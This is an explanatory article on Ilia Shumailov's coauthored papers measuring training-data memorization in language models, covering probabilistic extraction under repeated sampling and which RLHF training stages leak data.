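# Ilia Shumailov's coauthored work on measuring memorization in language models

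## What memorization means and what the papers set out to measure

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, called its training data. Most of what it produces is new wording, but it occasionally reproduces a passage of the training data exactly or nearly exactly. The passage may be a person's phone number, a company's private source code or a page from a copyrighted novel. Researchers say that a model has memorized a training example if it encodes information specific to that example. Prompting the model to output a memorized example is called extraction.

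Some developers test for this when they release a model and publish the result as a rate. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) defines the "memorization rate" as the share of the model's generations that match its training data. The test uses passages sampled from across that data. Gemma 3's rate was far lower than those of Google's earlier models, and an automatic scanner found no personal information in the matching outputs. Google's report on a larger model family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives much the same two findings. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists "the risk of recitation" among the reasons for filtering the training data.

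A rate of this kind is based on one attempt per passage. It also gives a single figure for a model that may have gone through several kinds of training, each with its own data. Ilia Shumailov, who works on machine learning and computer security, coauthored two papers that address these limitations.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025) replaced the yes-or-no result of a single query with the probability that a passage turns up at least once in a series of queries. Their paper, *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, appeared in April 2025 at NAACL, the computational linguistics conference for the Americas. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) asked which of the data used at the different stages of training the finished model memorizes. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a model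 to people's preferences. Pappu and colleagues first posted the paper on 17 June 2024, and it appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025.

Shumailov is fifth of the nine authors on the NAACL paper. He is third of four on the RLHF paper, which lists the other three as equal contributors. Both papers give his affiliation as Google DeepMind. As of October 2025, he described himself on his web page as building a company to secure AI.

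### From probabilities to text

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate rule, called the decoding scheme, picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The choice of rule matters a good deal for measuring memorization, because the same model can repeat a training passage under one rule and never repeat it under another.

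In an invented example, the training data contain the sentence "The spare key is under the pot by the door", and a user types "The spare key is under the". For simplicity, only four tokens have any chance of coming next. The table gives each token's chance under different decoding schemes.

| Next token | Model's own probabilities | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
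| mat | 50% | 100% | 68% | 38% | 62.5% |
| pot | 30% | 0% | 25% | 29% | 37.5% |
| stone | 15% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 0% |
| sofa | 5% | 0% | 1% | 12% | 0% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. The other schemes draw at random. Temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If $y(v)$ is the raw score the model gives to token $v$, then the probability of drawing $v$ at temperature $T$ is

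$$\frac{e^{y(v)/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{y(u)/T}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At $T=1$ this is the model's own distribution. A higher temperature flattens it, and as $T$ approaches zero the draw approaches greedy decoding. Top-k sampling instead throws away everything except the $k$ most probable tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and draws from those. With $k=1$ it is greedy decoding again. In their main experiments Hayes and colleagues use $k=40$ and $T=1$.

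The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Suppose the most likely token after "mat" is a full stop, at 40%, and the most likely token after "pot" is "by", at 90%. Then "mat" followed by a full stop has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, and "pot by" has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%. Greedy decoding always outputs the less probable of the two because it selects "mat" before the next token is considered, so it never produces the training sentence. If "the door" is nearly certain after "pot by", sampling from the model's own distribution produces that sentence in about one attempt out of four.

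### The standard test

Researchers usually measure extraction using the definition in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string is extractable with $k$ tokens of context if it immediately follows some $k$-token string in the training data and the model produces it when prompted with those $k$ tokens under greedy decoding. The paper gives the example of a training set that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

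The test is now called discoverable extraction, and Hayes and colleagues define it without fixing the decoding scheme. They split a training example $z$ into a prefix of $a$ tokens, $z_{1:a}$, and a suffix of $k$ tokens, $z_{a+1:a+k}$, then prompt the model with the prefix and generate $k$ tokens. The example is discoverably extractable if those tokens match the suffix exactly. If even one token is wrong, the example doesn't count as extractable, even if the output still reveals everything of interest.

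The prefix and the suffix are usually 50 tokens each, though some researchers have used 32 and 32. In the data that Carlini and colleagues used, 50 tokens came to about 127 characters or 25 words, longer than a typical English sentence, which makes an accidental match unlikely for ordinary prose. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* uses the 50-token split but also counts a passage as "approximately memorized" if the output is within a 10% edit distance of the true suffix, which allows for small insertions, deletions and substitutions. Approximate memorization was roughly 24 times as common as exact memorization on average, so a model's memorization rate is hard to interpret without knowing which criterion was used.

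The result also depends on prefix length. Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of their test sequences from a 6-billion-parameter model when they gave it 50 tokens of context, and 65% when they gave it 450, because the longer context made the true continuation more probable. They had deliberately filled the sample with text that occurs many times in the training data, so neither figure estimates the rate for the whole training set.

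Many deployed systems sample their output, but Carlini and colleagues used greedy decoding, partly to limit computation. They estimated that running every sequence in an 800-gigabyte training set through their largest model would take more than 30 years on a single graphics processor, so they tested subsets of roughly 50,000 sequences. Greedy decoding needs only one query per sequence, because a second would return the same text.

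Researchers also use greedy decoding because they can't list and compare every possible 50-token sequence to check whether the training suffix is among the model's most probable continuations. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) calls greedy decoding a "cheap proxy" for finding a high-probability continuation, and describes the greedy test as still the most common one.

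Carlini and colleagues knew that the proxy was imperfect. They compared it with beam search, which tracks many candidate sequences and returns the most probable one it finds. With 100 candidates, beam search extracted just under 2 percentage points more on average, and 5.6 at most, which must have looked like good evidence that the decoding scheme hardly mattered. They left out random sampling because they wanted to uncover as much memorized text as possible, and earlier work had found that sampling makes a model's output more novel.

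That argument is sensible for a single query, but it doesn't cover a user who asks the same question fifty times. Greedy decoding also hides how close the choice between tokens was at each step. As *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out, it gives all the weight to the top token even when the model assigns that token a very low probability.

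### The three stages of RLHF

Before the second paper, researchers had mostly looked for memorization of data from pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, or from ordinary fine-tuning afterwards. Most deployed models then go through RLHF, which uses other kinds of data. Pappu and colleagues studied memorization of this data in code completion, where an assistant suggests how to continue a developer's program. The developer accepts a suggestion, perhaps by pressing tab, or rejects it by typing something else, and these reactions can become training data.

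Starting from a pre-trained model, RLHF has three stages:

1. **Fine-tuning.** The model trains on examples of the task, in this case real or synthetic code. It learns to predict the text of each example token by token, much as in pre-training.
2. **Reward modeling.** A separate model, the reward model, trains on completions that people have labelled as good or bad. It learns to give a positive score to the good ones and a negative score to the bad ones.
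3. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model receives prompts and writes its own completions. The reward model scores them, and training adjusts the fine-tuned model so that its completions score higher. This stage uses only the prompts. If the dataset also has target answers, the developers discard them, because the score does the work that the answer did during fine-tuning.

Text from the three datasets therefore reaches the finished model by very different routes. Fine-tuning directly trains the model to reproduce its examples. The finished model is never trained on the text of the reward model's examples, unless the same examples also occur in another stage. They can influence it only through a score, one number per completion. The last stage does give the model its prompts, but as questions to answer. These differences suggest that fine-tuning examples leak most, but this is a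 guess until it is measured.

Pappu and colleagues focus mainly on the reward model's data because, they say, it usually contains the highest proportion of sensitive material. This data is expensive because people label it, and providers often collect it continuously from their users. If the finished model did not reproduce it, a company could train on private interactions with less risk of revealing them to other people.

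One more ingredient of the last stage affects memorization. Left to chase the score alone, a model can drift into odd outputs that the reward model happens to like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In symbols, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{FT}}\right),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for completion $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{FT}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started from. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; it is zero when the two are identical. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of this KL penalty.

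No setting of $\alpha$ is obviously safe. A large $\alpha$ keeps the model close to its starting point and so should preserve whatever it memorized in fine-tuning, while a small $\alpha$ allows it to lose some of that and to overfit the new prompts.

Direct preference learning trains a language model directly on human preference data, without a reward model. Pappu and colleagues tested one such method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), in which the model that users will later query is trained on both the preferred and rejected texts.

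### What counts as memorized

Both papers define memorization narrowly in a footnote. Pappu and colleagues say a model has memorized certain training examples if appropriate instructions can induce it to generate very close copies of them. They do not mean that the model "contains" its training data in the sense that anyone could retrieve an arbitrary piece of it without specialized software or algorithms. Hayes and colleagues similarly say that models hold no bit-for-bit copies. Both papers' claims are about some examples under some prompts, so a rate of, say, 5% does not mean that a user can retrieve any chosen twentieth of the training set.

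Taken literally, though, "appropriate instructions" is too broad, because a capable chatbot will copy nearly any text if the prompt includes it along with a request to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested this on the open model OLMo 2 32B Instruct in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, which shares three authors with the NAACL paper. The model repeated passages from inside and outside its training data at equal rates, so its success with the training passages was no evidence of memorization. Discoverable extraction avoids the crudest version of this problem by prompting with only the opening of an example.

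Some text is predictable enough that a model can complete it correctly without having memorized it. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to a model of similar size with different training data. It completed about 6% of them correctly, compared with 40% for the model trained on those passages. Many of the 6% were number sequences, stock phrases or repeated tokens. Pappu and colleagues account for this by also requiring that a control model, which never trained on the example, fails to reproduce it.

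A failed extraction does not prove that a model hasn't memorized a passage. Cooper and colleagues distinguish the two ideas. Memorization means, loosely, that the model gives a particular training sequence unusually high probability, while extraction is the narrower event of the model producing that sequence in response to a prompt. An extraction test can miss a memorized passage because no prompt reliably produces it, or because the tester did not try a decoding scheme that readily would. The sentence about the spare key is an example of the second case, since the standard greedy test would record it as not extractable.

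## Extraction as a probability over repeated queries

Hayes and colleagues found real counterparts to the spare-key sentence in Pythia, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI trained on a public text collection called the Pile. In their main example, they prompted the 12-billion-parameter version, Pythia 12B, with the first 50 tokens of a training passage. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens correctly. The model ranked the true 37th token second, so greedy decoding chose a different token and the output then drifted from the training text. Given the correct preceding text, the model ranked every remaining token of the true passage first. The standard test still classed the passage as "not extractable" because one token out of 50 ranked second.

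With top-40 sampling, the same prompt produces the whole 50-token suffix 16.2% of the time. Greedy decoding doesn't extract the suffix even under the 10% error tolerance in Google's report on Gemma 3, because its output has a normalized edit distance of 16% from the true suffix. Normalized edit distance is the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.

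Some of the other misses differ from the original text by a single fact. Given the opening of a Wikipedia article on the Japanese handball player Yoshihiro Nikawadori, greedy decoding puts him at the 1984 Summer Olympics instead of the 1988 Games. Top-40 sampling produces the article's version 9% of the time.

A user who samples repeatedly gets wrong versions of a memorized string along with the right one. Hayes and colleagues argue that this offers little protection, because people can check many sensitive strings, such as credit card numbers, by other means. The argument is weaker when no outside check exists, because the user can't tell which output is correct.

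### The definition and the formula

A training example is split into a prefix and a suffix. For a given model and decoding scheme, $p_z$ is the probability that a single query with the prefix returns the exact suffix. The example is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the probability that the suffix appears at least once in $n$ independent queries is at least $p$. Setting both $n$ and $p$ to 1 gives the ordinary yes-or-no test.

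One query misses the suffix with probability $1-p_z$, so $n$ independent queries all miss it with probability $(1-p_z)^n$. The example therefore qualifies if

$$1-(1-p_z)^n \ge p.$$

Moving the terms around gives $(1-p_z)^n \le 1-p$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\log(1-p_z)$, which is negative and so flips the inequality, gives the number of queries:

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}.$$

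For the Pythia passage, $p_z$ is 0.162. A user needs 4 queries for a 50% chance of seeing the suffix, 14 for a 90% chance and 40 for a 99.9% chance. The suffix takes about six queries to appear on average, but a user who stops after six has a 35% chance of not having seen it.

Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't recommend a particular $n$ or $p$, because a developer might tolerate easy extraction of stock phrases but not of personal data. They suggest estimating how many queries an attacker could make and checking that extraction would take more, perhaps with a rate limit to cap the number of queries.

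Measuring all this doesn't require running the $n$ queries. The tester already has the true suffix, so a single pass over the known text is enough:

1. Feed the passage to the model and record the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens at each position, given the true text so far.
2. Adjust those probabilities for the decoding scheme, here top-40 sampling.
3. Multiply together the resulting probabilities of the 50 true suffix tokens. The product is $p_z$.

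Calculating the probability with the formula takes no more computation than the greedy test. To check the formula, Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages with Pythia 6.9B, and the results matched. The formula requires access to the model's probabilities, so anyone who sees only the generated text still has to sample.

It also works only for exact matches. Hayes and colleagues define a looser version that accepts any output within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true suffix, but its probability is a sum over every acceptable output, and there are too many to add up. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing one token in a 50-token suffix gives about 1.6 million variants, and replacing two gives about 1.25 trillion. (The paper prints 39.2 million, apparently because it doesn't square the vocabulary size.) The sum can instead be estimated by drawing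 samples and counting the near matches. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* presents a method that needs less computation, a beam search that gives a lower bound on the total and takes roughly as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

Other researchers have used the definition. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, includes it only for exact matches. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts it to models that don't have to generate text from left to right.

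### Results on the Enron emails

The main experiments use 10,000 examples from the Enron emails in the Pile. Each example has the usual 50-token prompt and 50-token continuation, and sampling is again top-40. Hayes and colleagues warn that the extraction rates may not hold for the training data as a whole, and they found lower rates on Wikipedia passages.

For any fixed $p$, the share of extractable emails rises with the number of queries and then levels off at a maximum rate. The table compares this maximum rate with the greedy rate.

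| Model | Greedy rate | Maximum rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% | 7.74 points | 7.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% | 13 points | 5.2 |

Hayes and colleagues conclude that greedy decoding underestimates extraction more severely for larger models. This is true of the gap in percentage points, but they don't compare the ratios of the repeated-query rate to the greedy rate, which fall from about 7 for the smaller model to about 5 for the larger one. Multiplying the larger model's greedy rate by seven would therefore overestimate its extraction rate.

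Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. If a passage counts as extracted only when a user has at least an even chance of seeing it ($p=0.5$), the extraction rate for Pythia 2.8B doesn't approach the greedy rate of 1.3% until the user has made more than 17 queries. At $p=0.999$, it takes more than 169 queries. An ordinary user who samples with fewer queries would extract a smaller share of passages than the greedy rate.

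This happens because greedy decoding selects the true token whenever it ranks first, however small its lead. If each of the 50 suffix tokens has a probability of 90%, greedy decoding produces the suffix every time. Sampling produces it about 0.5% of the time, or once in roughly 190 queries.

The two thresholds look like separate findings, but they are the same one, a point Hayes and colleagues don't make. Put 17 queries and $p=0.5$ into the formula and $p_z$ comes out at about 4%. Put in 169 queries and $p=0.999$ and it is again about 4%. Both therefore say that roughly 1.3% of the emails have a $p_z$ of at least 4%. More generally, the rate for any $n$ and $p$ is simply the share of examples for which

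$$p_z \ge 1-(1-p)^{1/n}.$$

Changing $p$ stretches or squeezes the curve along the query axis but adds no new information about the model, because every curve is computed from the same distribution of $p_z$ over the examples. Several curves for one model therefore shouldn't count as several pieces of evidence. The curves are still useful because "17 queries for an even chance" is easier to judge than "a 4% chance per query".

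The distribution does contain information that the greedy rate lacks. Pythia 1B has a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, another EleutherAI model trained on the Pile, but under sampling GPT-Neo has the higher rate at every $n$ for the same $p$. A developer who looked only at greedy rates would wrongly pick GPT-Neo as the safer model. Pythia 1B's greedy rate of 0.76% amounts to only 76 emails, so this case is better evidence that rankings can reverse than of how the two models compare in general.

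The 9.04% maximum rate for Pythia 2.8B is the share of suffixes that top-40 sampling can produce. Under this scheme, a suffix can never appear if any of its tokens falls outside the 40 most probable at that point, which gives roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 suffixes a probability of exactly zero. Hayes and colleagues report that figure in an appendix but don't draw this conclusion about the maximum. Sampling from the model's full distribution gives every suffix some chance, so with unlimited queries the maximum would be 100%. The maximum therefore depends on the cutoff of 40 as well as the model, and it isn't an upper bound on what the model has memorized.

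Much of it is also impractical to extract. At $p=0.9$ and 500,000 queries, the extraction rate for Pythia 2.8B is 4.4%, less than half the maximum.

A non-zero probability also doesn't show that the model has seen the text. Cooper and colleagues tested a different model, OLMo 2 32B, on Wikipedia passages from after its training cutoff. Under top-40 sampling, 10.4% of the 50-token suffixes had a non-zero probability. Subtracting 10.4% from 9.04% would not be valid, because the model and the text are different. But evidence of memorization clearly requires a stricter criterion than a non-zero probability.

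### When a rare match counts as memorization

With enough attempts, a model may also produce predictable text that it never memorized. Hayes and colleagues tested for this by repeating the measurement on 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam-classification dataset that Pythia 2.8B had not seen. At $p=0.9$ and 500,000 queries, 0.3% of the unseen emails counted as extractable, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. They conclude that the matches in their measurements are almost surely due to memorization.

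That seems right for most of the matches, but the comparison is loose because a spam dataset and a company's internal mail may differ in how predictable they are, regardless of which one the model trained on. The check also doesn't establish where to set the threshold for an individual email.

Cooper and colleagues class such checks, including some of their own, as informal sanity checks. They use unseen text to set the threshold itself. The tester collects $N$ unseen passages that resemble the training passages in source, format and length, computes $p_z$ for each, and chooses an acceptable false-positive rate $\alpha$. The threshold is the $K$-th highest score among the unseen passages, where

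$$K=\lfloor \alpha(N+1)\rfloor.$$

With 5,000 unseen passages and $\alpha=0.1\%$, $K$ is 5, so a passage counts as memorized only if it scores higher than the fifth-highest unseen one. If the passage were also unseen, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking, so its probability of landing in the top five would be 5/5,001. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution, provided that the two sets are well matched and the unseen passages really are unseen.

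They applied this to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the cutoff. Under greedy decoding with 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, compared with a false-positive floor of 1.84% from the later passages. About a quarter of the apparent extraction can therefore be explained without memorization. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single unseen match behind that floor contained older text.

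Under top-40 sampling, the calibrated threshold was 0.95 for 10-token suffixes, meaning near-certain generation, but only about 9 in a million for 50-token suffixes, the length used in the Enron results. The most generous Enron setting quoted above, 500,000 queries at $p=0.9$, corresponds to a $p_z$ of about 5 in a million. The Enron check therefore used roughly the right threshold, if thresholds carry over at all between such different models and texts.

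The calibration is sensitive to even a few bad control passages. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 "unseen" passages contained text from before the cutoff. Removing them raised the estimated memorization rate at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%. Such contamination makes the estimate too low, while control passages that poorly match the tested ones can make it too high.

Copyright disputes usually concern a particular work, not an average over a dataset. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* applied the $p_z$ measure to 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. It moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of 10 characters and counted a suffix as extracted if $p_z$ was at least 0.1%. Most models had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *Harry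 Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, even though its average extraction rate over random passages from the same collection of books was only about 0.6%.

The 0.1% threshold was deliberately high, and Cooper and colleagues replaced it with one calibrated for each book. For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, they used his 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*, which came out after Llama 3.1 was trained, as the control. They removed quotations of older text from the control, took the highest remaining $p_z$ and rounded it up to the next power of ten, which gave $10^{-21}$. At that threshold, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, measured as the share of the book's text characters that lie in at least one suffix with a higher $p_z$.

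One control book isn't enough to establish a false-positive rate, and matching by author is only a best effort. Still, the result doesn't depend on the exact threshold, since 55.6% of the book remains above it even when it is raised by a factor of 100,000. The procedure also doesn't flag all training text as memorized. In Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data, only one window exceeded its threshold.

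Most of this memorized text is impractical to extract by sampling. A suffix with a probability of $10^{-21}$ needs about $3\times10^{21}$ queries for a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand queries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 queries, a user could extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* at that level of confidence.

Cooper and colleagues therefore revise the definition of extractable memorization to require that a passage score above a threshold set by matched unseen text, and that a fixed procedure generate it within $n$ queries with probability at least $1-\delta$. The original measure lacked the first condition. For sampling, the second is the same as (n, p)-discoverable extraction with $p=1-\delta$.

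The revised definition also allows procedures other than sampling, provided they use a comparable amount of compute. For *The Da Vinci Code*, a beam search that returned 800 candidates per prompt used about as much compute as 20 samples. It recovered exact passages, covering 1.8% of the book, that sampling would be unlikely to produce in 100,000 attempts. A passage with a low $p_z$ is therefore hard to extract by resampling, but a better search method may still recover it.

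## What each stage of alignment training memorizes

Code is especially easy for a model to complete correctly without having memorized it. Any competent model will close the bracket in the unfinished line `range(10`, so a correct completion isn't evidence of memorization. Code is also repetitive, so the model can copy a variable name or function call from elsewhere in the prompt. Pappu and colleagues therefore needed a stricter test than checking whether the completion matched the training data.

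Their models fill gaps in code. The prompt contains the code before the gap and often the code after it. If the model has memorized the example, it should reproduce the missing code, which is the target.

### A control for good guessing

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) introduced the comparison with models that never trained on an example, in order to set aside common knowledge, which a model can learn from many documents. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition as

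$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\left[L(A(S),x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{S'\not\ni x}\left[L(A(S'),x)\right].$$

Here $A(S)$ is the model trained on a subset $S$ of the data, and $L$ is its accuracy on example $x$. The formula takes the average accuracy of models that trained on $x$ and subtracts the average accuracy of models that did not. Estimating this difference takes a lot of compute. The original experiments used 400 trained models, according to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024).

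Pappu and colleagues reduce this to a yes-or-no test with two models. The first trains on the whole dataset, and the control trains on the same dataset without $x$. The example is counterfactually memorized if, under greedy decoding, the first model's output is within a normalized edit distance of 0.1 of the target and the control's output is not.

Even this version needs a new control for every example, so they used one fixed control for all the main experiments. It had trained on 100,000 public code examples and none of the test data.

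The shortcut probably overstates somewhat how much a model memorizes in direct training. A true control for one example would be a model trained on all the others, which would have picked up their common style. The fixed control was not trained on that style, so a model that learned it and then guessed a target correctly would count as having memorized the target. One of the memorized examples printed in the paper contains an arbitrary 11-digit number, which no model is likely to guess. Another is a routine function for hashing a password, which a model trained on the rest of the dataset might conceivably write without having memorized it.

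To remove the easiest guesses, Pappu and colleagues drop targets that are shorter than 10 tokens or have a normalized edit distance below 0.5 from text in the prompt. They also slide a window the length of the target along the model's output and keep the smallest distance. This matters because models tend to write longer completions after RLHF. In one case, the output is the exact target followed by more lines. The ordinary distance of 0.82 would hide the match, but the sliding distance is 0.

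### The synthetic code

The test data are 6,554 short Python programs written by Google's Gemini Ultra model. Each performs a cryptographic task, such as encrypting a message, with a library called `legitimate_crypto`. The library doesn't exist, so the model being tested can't have learned about it in pre-training.

A line opens a file in 2,992 of the programs. Pappu and colleagues replaced the file path in 1,489 of these with one of 100 invented paths that resemble personal data, such as `/User/MeganCollins/Documents/Research/ProjectX`, and labelled them as good completions. They kept the original paths in the other 1,503 and labelled those as bad. The labels were meant to teach the reward model to favor the invented paths, which gives those paths their best chance of reaching the finished model. Each invented path occurs in about 15 programs, so it should be easier to memorize than a secret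 that occurs once.

The remaining programs test memorization of full examples. The target is a randomly chosen line of code, always with a good label. Subtracting the other programs from the total leaves 3,562, but the results refer to 3,526. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may be due to two swapped digits.

### Fine-tuning data after reinforcement learning

The main model was Gemini Nano-1, which has 1.8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on data that included the synthetic code, it had memorized 319 of the full examples, about 9% by either count. It repeated the invented file paths in 54.8% of completions.

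Pappu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with other prompts and a reward model that was not trained on the synthetic code. They used three different weights α on the KL penalty, which keeps the model near its starting point. Across the three settings, between 43% and 47% of the 319 full examples remained memorized. Memorization of the file paths depended much more on α. The table also gives each model's score on a benchmark for filling in a single missing line of code.

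| Model | File paths repeated | Share of the original rate | Single-line benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.8% | | 50.7% |
| α = 0.5 | 54.8% | 100% | 51.9% |
| α = 0.1 | 46.8% | 85% | 43.1% |
| α = 0.005 | 12.6% | 23% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract says that examples memorized in fine-tuning will "in the majority of cases" remain memorized after RLHF. That is true of the file paths at the two larger values of α, but it is wrong for the full examples, because at each setting fewer than half of them remained memorized. The data do support the conclusion that reinforcement learning can't be relied on to remove what a model memorized in fine-tuning.

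The low rate at α = 0.005 is also less attractive than it looks, because the model lost more than half of its benchmark score. But general damage can't be the whole explanation for the low rate, because the same model kept roughly as many of the full examples as the other two did.

Wholesale forgetting also seems unlikely at α = 0.5, where the model stays close to its starting point. Its file-path rate did not change, yet more than half of the 319 full examples no longer passed. Many may have been near misses, like the Pythia passage that greedy decoding missed by a single token. Comparing each target's probability before and after reinforcement learning would show how many, but Pappu and colleagues measured only greedy outputs. They chose greedy decoding because it is simple and Carlini and colleagues had found similar rates with beam search.

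### Reward-model data and prompts

To test whether the reward model's training data could leak into a model through reinforcement learning, Pappu and colleagues trained a reward model on the synthetic code and checked that it gave high scores to the good file-path examples and low scores to the bad ones. They then ran reinforcement learning on the control model, using this reward model and the synthetic code's prompts without their targets. They started from the control model so that none of the synthetic code could have leaked in through fine-tuning. For comparison, they fine-tuned another model directly on the synthetic code.

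The directly fine-tuned model memorized 17.6% of the full examples, compared with 0.9% for the model that received only prompts and scores. The rates for the file paths were 50% and 0%.

The direction of this result is convincing, but the size of the gap depends on how aggressive the fine-tuning was. Pappu and colleagues list learning rates, which set the size of each training step, of 0.005 to 0.01 for the directly fine-tuned model and 0.000005 to 0.0001 for the control, which also trained for half as many passes over its data. The directly fine-tuned model scored 51% on the single-line benchmark, compared with the control's 71%, so it appears to have lost general ability as it memorized. With lower learning rates and fewer passes, it might well have memorized less.

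The 17.6% isn't a stable figure for direct fine-tuning either. The model in the previous experiment used the same learning rates and number of passes but memorized only about 9% of the full examples. The two models trained on different amounts of public code alongside the synthetic programs, but the paper doesn't say whether this caused the difference.

The 0.9%, about 32 examples, may not all come from the reward model. The reinforcement learning prompts included the code surrounding each target, which could have helped the model guess the target. A better control would be a model trained with the same prompts but with scores from a reward model that wasn't trained on the synthetic code. Pappu and colleagues trained a very similar model for another experiment but didn't use it here.

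They also tried a weak KL penalty, because a strong one might by itself prevent the model from memorizing the reward model's data. At α = 0.005, the model collapsed and answered every prompt with "#", the symbol that starts a comment in Python. Comments make up 40–50% of the lines in the full examples, and every target in them was labeled good, so the reward model had probably learned to score comments highly. A model that prints only "#" can't reproduce anything it has memorized, so this run provides little evidence about leakage.

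The records of these runs are also confusing. The paper's table of training runs lists α = 0.0005 and α = 0.25 for this model, not the 0.005 in the text, and the text doesn't give the α that produced the 0.9%. In the table, the run with the much weaker penalty did as well on the benchmarks as the model it started from, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse at 0.005.

In a more informative run, Pappu and colleagues trained a reward model on the file-path examples alone, so that it wouldn't learn to favor comments, and again set α to 0.005. This time the model didn't collapse. It scored 66% on the single-line benchmark after 177 passes over the data, and the researchers found no demonstrable memorization.

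The model also memorized very few of the prompts used in reinforcement learning. The test here used prompts of at least 100 tokens, gave the model 50 tokens and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Even with the weakest penalty, the model had memorized fewer than 0.5% of the prompts after 70 passes. Stronger penalties lowered the rate, and a tenfold increase in the learning rate nearly doubled the rate measured after 14 passes.

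Pappu and colleagues repeated the work with the larger Gemini Pro as the finished model and Gemini Nano-1 as the reward model, adding a public code-completion dataset and two datasets of ordinary language. Prompt memorization rose slightly but stayed below 1%, and very few of the reward model's examples showed signs of memorization. But the new reward-data checks are easier to pass than the original experiment, because the added datasets supplied the reward model with one set of examples and reinforcement learning with another. The finished model therefore didn't train on the prompts whose completions it might have leaked, though many real systems may work this way.

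### Why a score passes on so little text

Pappu and colleagues call the low rate for reward-model data "perhaps unsurprising" because a reward is a low-information signal. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, make the argument more precise. Both kinds of training adjust the model $\pi$ by making some text $y$ more probable after a prompt $x$. Fine-tuning follows the gradient

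$$\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y$ comes from the training data. Reinforcement learning of the usual kind follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(y)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right],$$

where the model writes $y$ itself and $R(y)$ is the reward. In fine-tuning, every token of the training text is something to learn. In reinforcement learning, all the useful information from outside is in $R(y)$. If the reward is simply right or wrong and the model makes $k$ attempts at a prompt, that is at most $k$ bits.

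Morris and colleagues tested a consequence of this by training only 13 numbers in a model with 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while fine-tuning on worked answers raised it to only 83%. Fine-tuning apparently needed more trainable parameters, which fits the idea that it stores irrelevant details along with useful ones, although they did not measure memorization.

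Counting bits doesn't settle how much reinforcement learning can memorize, because the scores in the code experiments are real numbers, which can carry more than one bit each, and the bits add up over many attempts. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats reinforcement learning's success on so little information as a puzzle.

Another obstacle in the second formula may matter more. A reward can only reinforce text that the model has already written. Suppose that a file path is ten tokens long and that the model gives each correct token a 10% chance. It will write the whole path about once in ten billion attempts, so the reward model will almost never score it. Partial matches could earn partial rewards and lead the model towards the path, but only if the reward model scores them higher than other plausible paths. The run that collapsed into "#" shows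 that training can easily reinforce a short, common feature that the model was already likely to produce.

By the same reasoning, the protection should be weaker for text to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability, for example because it occurred in pre-training. The experiments couldn't test this because the synthetic code was designed to be new to the model.

### RLHF compared with direct preference learning

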